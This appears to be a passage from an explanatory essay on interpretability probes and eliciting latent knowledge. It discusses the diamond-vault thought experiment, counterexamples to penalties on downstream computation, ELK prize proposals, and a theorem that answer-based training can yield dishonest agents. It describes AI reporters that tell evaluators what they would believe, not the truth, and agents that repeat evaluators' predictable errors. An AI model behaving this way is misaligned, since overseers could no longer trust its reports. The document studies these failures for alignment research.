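A researcher who chooses the more accurate probe gets the wrong one. It fails in all 20 cases where the app is mistaken, which is when the shop most needs the probe to work. Even a million training cases wouldn't fix this, because on more data of the same kind the wrong probe would still score 98% and the right one 97%.

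Combining the two readings doesn't help either. If their errors are independent and arrivals are as common as non-arrivals, the best weight for each reading is the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89 for the app and ln(0.97/0.03) = 3.48 for the fact. The app has the larger weight, so the combined probe matches the app whenever the two conflict.

The problem gets worse if the people who label the data can see only the app. The first probe then scores 100% and the second about 95%, so the researcher would have no sign that anything was wrong.

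In this example, the parcel's arrival causes the app's message, but the network has to infer the arrival from the message. The message is therefore available in earlier layers than the arrival and takes less computation to represent.

### Easy features take up more room

Networks also tend to represent such easy quantities more strongly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned Feature Representations Are Biased by Complexity, Learning Order, Position, and More*, trained networks to output several features of their inputs, some easy to compute, such as those a weighted sum can detect, and some harder. The task gave all the features equal importance and the networks learned them equally well, but the easy ones accounted for much more of the variation in the activations. Features that a network learned earlier also accounted for more of the variation than those it learned later.

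Suppose a network stores an easy feature and a hard one along separate directions. Each feature takes the values −1 and 1 equally often, but the network multiplies the easy one by 5. The output layer can give the hard feature five times the weight, so that both affect the output equally. But the easy feature has a variance of 25 and the hard one has a variance of 1, so the easy feature accounts for 96% of the total. A researcher who counts the directions needed to cover 95% of the variance would find one and miss half of what the network computes. Researchers used the same measure to get the figure of about ten directions for networks tracking five hidden processes.

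Probes can inherit the bias. Researchers often penalize a probe's squared weights to keep it from fitting noise, and in this example the penalty for reading the hard feature would be 25 times as large as for the easy one. If the two features usually agree, as the parcel and the app do, the penalty favours the easy one even when both are equally accurate.

*Representation Biases* (2025), a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, showed that the bias distorts several standard analyses, including regression and comparisons of two systems' activations. Two networks may look alike because they share the easy features, even though they differ in the hard ones. The paper also gives the example of homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Nobody without the key could find the quantities such a system computes with in its internal states, so a system can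 use a quantity without having a readable representation of it.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The parcel example becomes more serious when nobody can check the facts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, takes in camera video and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People look at the predicted video and choose actions that seem to keep the diamond safe. Some actions might only make the video look good, for example by letting a thief put a screen in front of the camera. A predictor that gets such videos right must have some internal record of the screen. The problem is to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions from that record.

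The obvious method is to train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to know the right answer. At least two reporters would do perfectly:

- The *direct translator* finds the predictor's variables for the diamond and puts them into human terms.
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video and works out what a person who saw it would believe.

They differ only when the video misleads people, which never happens in the training data. The human simulator is like the probe that reads the app, trained on labels from people who can see only the app. It works from effect to cause, and would do so even if the predictor followed the causal order.

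Since the answers cannot distinguish the two kinds of reporter, Christiano and colleagues looked for a way to penalize how a reporter computes them. One idea was to penalize complexity, because simulating a person takes a complicated program. But a predictor might describe the vault atom by atom, and translating that description into "there is a diamond" could be even more complicated. Penalizing computation time has a similar weakness.

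### Penalizing downstream variables

A more promising idea was to use the predictor's order of computation. If the predictor simulates events in the vault in the order they happen, it computes the predicted video last. The direct translator needs only the variables for the diamond, which the predictor computes before the video, whereas the human simulator needs the finished video. The proposal therefore lets the reporter read any of the predictor's activations, and penalizes it for all the computation needed to produce the ones it reads.

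Suppose a thief covers the camera with a fake picture and takes the diamond, and much later the picture tears. The predictor needs 30 units of computation to reach the theft and 100 to complete the video.

| Reporter | Charge for the activations it reads | Its own computation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Human simulator | 100 | 15 | 115 |

The penalty must also count the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, which carry no penalty, and redo the rest of the computation without being penalized.

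The proposal assumes that the predictor computes causes before effects. But a network might extrapolate the video directly from earlier frames, since most frames resemble the ones before them, and then derive the diamond's position from the predicted video. With the order reversed, the penalty would favour the human simulator.

### A belief settled before the fact

Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample that works even if the predictor follows the causal order perfectly. A very competent thief first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, then tries to steal the real one. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, that computation is enough to establish that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it actually is. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

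The penalty selects this reporter only if the shortcut saves computation in training, where all the labels are correct. Suppose that in 10 of 1,000 training scenes the thief tampers with the camera but then falls through a trapdoor, so the diamond is still there and the right answer is "yes". The predictor reaches the tampering after 20 units of computation and the trapdoor after 60. The shortcut saves 40 units in each of these scenes, or an average of 0.4 per training scene. If looking for the shortcut takes less than 0.4 units per scene, the dishonest reporter has a lower penalty than the honest one, and both answer correctly on every training scene. When a thief later tampers with the camera and takes the diamond, the dishonest reporter wrongly answers "yes" after 20 units.

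The order does not help because tampering changes the world's causal graph. Normally an arrow runs from the diamond to the video. Tampering is an intervention on the video, so it deletes that arrow. The video then depends on the tampering, which comes before the theft, so people's beliefs are no longer downstream of the diamond. The penalty relied on the deleted arrow, which is missing in the cases the penalty was meant to catch.

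The center then held a contest for better ideas. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* made this case, where the mistaken belief can be predicted before the truth, one of the conditions that a new proposal had to handle. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, 32 of 197 entries won prizes. Several tried other ways to exploit the distance between the facts and the video:

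- *Let the reporter read only a few activations of its choice.* Sometimes fewer are enough to predict the belief than to establish the fact, so the same counterexample applies.
- *Fix in advance which activations it may read.* A predictor might keep a list of statements about the world and add each wherever there is room, so nobody could say beforehand where the diamond will appear.
- *Show it a random selection.* If simulating a person takes far fewer activations than translating, nearly every selection that allows the second also allows the first.

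One contestant proposed to turn the reporter around. Instead of mapping activations to answers, a generator learns which activations, z, are likely given a question Q and an answer A. To answer a question, one tries each answer and picks the one with the highest value of

P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A)

The contestant expected a penalty on computation to favour honesty, because turning the statement "the diamond is there" into a diamond takes less computation than generating every world in which a person would say it.

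In a reply under the Alignment Research Center's announcement, Christiano (evidently the author, because the contestant refers to "Paul's notation") suggests a counterexample. The generator might fill in the variables in an adaptive order, sometimes producing the tampered observations before what is really happening in the vault. It starts by treating the person's answer as correct, so it gives hidden tampering a very low probability. But once it has generated hidden tampering, it stops relying on the answer.

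The reply gives no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the generator gives hidden tampering a probability of 1 in 10,000 if the answer is "yes" and 1 in 100,000 if it is "no", because people rarely say "no" when the video shows a diamond. Once tampering has occurred, the generator gives theft a probability of 0.9 whatever the answer. If the predictor's activations show both tampering and theft, that combination is ten times as probable under "yes" as under "no", so the method reports that the diamond is safe unless "no" was far more likely to begin with.

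Here too, the generator fills in the observations first because they come first physically, and what happens to the diamond depends on them. Christiano said the sketch was not yet formal and was harder to make work than the original counterexample. The contestant objected that this would make the generator neither faster nor more accurate, but later noted that they no longer endorsed the objection.

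### What feedback on answers cannot guarantee

These counterexamples deal with one proposal at a time. The impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues applies more generally to training that judges only an agent's answers. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the value that the agent itself considers most probable. A football referee who follows a linesman's mistaken call is honest without being truthful. Their main theorem assumes the following:

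- An evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess.
- The guess is right under all training conditions, but wrong under at least one other condition.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that answer optimally in training. This means that, as far as the developers know, it could produce any of them.
- The agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and each question clearly refers to one of them.

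Training may produce an agent that reports what the evaluator would think. This conclusion comes from a proof comparing the goal of being right with the goal of agreeing with the evaluator.

| Conditions | Diamond | Evaluator's guess | Best answer for being right | Best answer for agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | there | there | there | there |
| Training | gone | gone | gone | gone |
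| New | gone | there | gone | there |

An agent that always seeks agreement answers optimally in every training condition, so an indifferent method could produce it. This agent will give a false answer in the third row even though its own model of the world is correct.

A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the agent can predict some of the mistakes, repeating them earns more reward than avoiding them, so every agent that answers optimally is dishonest. The proof must also show that the agent knows these answers are wrong. It does this with Richens and Everitt's theorem on robust agents, so it relies on that theorem's assumptions.

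The main theorem shows only that a dishonest agent is possible, not how probable it is. The result depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, which may not hold because gradient descent has an inductive bias and might prefer the honest agent. The abstract rules out every method that depends only on behaviour, which is slightly more than the proof shows. A method whose bias always led to honesty would be an exception, although developers could not confirm this from answers given in training.

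The theorem also does not apply to methods that prefer some agents because of how they compute their answers. The downstream penalty is one such method, so it needed its own counterexample. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback during training. That would require a probe that detects the agent's belief rather than the evaluator's likely verdict, which is the same problem as in the example of the parcel and the app.

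### Separating a fact from its evidence

The most direct check is to score probes on cases where the fact and the evidence disagree. In the parcel example, the fact probe has the higher overall accuracy only if the app is wrong in more than 3% of cases, which is the fact probe's own error rate. On the 20 disagreements alone, the fact probe gets about 19 right and the other probe gets none, so a handful of such cases would be enough to tell them apart. Negated statements similarly distinguish a probe for truth from one for association, and a photograph of a dead bulb distinguishes a probe for the switch from one for the lamp.

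Interventions can show which quantity the model uses, if the researcher chooses the inputs carefully. She might copy the activations along the app probe's direction from a case where the parcel is still on its way into a case where it has arrived. The model may well then offer a refund. But the model infers the arrival from the app, so this swap would work whether the direction represents the app's status or the arrival itself. A better test uses two cases in which the app shows "delivered" but only one parcel has arrived. Copying the app's direction between them changes nothing, while copying the direction for the arrival should change the response.

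Abram Demski's entry in the contest applied interventions to the vault. The reporter has to find the smallest change to the predictor's activations that would switch its own answer from "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone". The predictor then recomputes everything that follows, and the reporter answers new questions without being told about the change. If the video still shows a diamond, a human simulator will say that the diamond is there, and the person who asked for the change can tell that this answer is wrong. The center's counterexample is a reporter that hides a record of the change in the activations, reads it afterwards and gives the expected answers. These answers match the prediction for the wrong reason, as happens with swaps that work through a normally inactive part of the network.

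Testing a probe on new cases is a useful check when those cases offer different evidence. A probe that reads the app should fail on parcels from a courier without one, where the model has to rely on what customers write. Success on a second courier with a similar app would prove little. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model could represent arrivals separately for each courier, just as the truth directions for different tasks turned out to be nearly unrelated. Training a new probe on the second courier would show whether the information is there, and comparing it with a baseline that uses only the wording would show whether the probe needed the activations.

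All three checks are easiest to use when someone knows the facts. For the vault, Christiano and colleagues consider having developers stage thefts that fool their coworkers and label the results correctly. This would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates the people who staged the thefts, and a capable enough system could find ways to tamper with the camera that none of those people had thought of.
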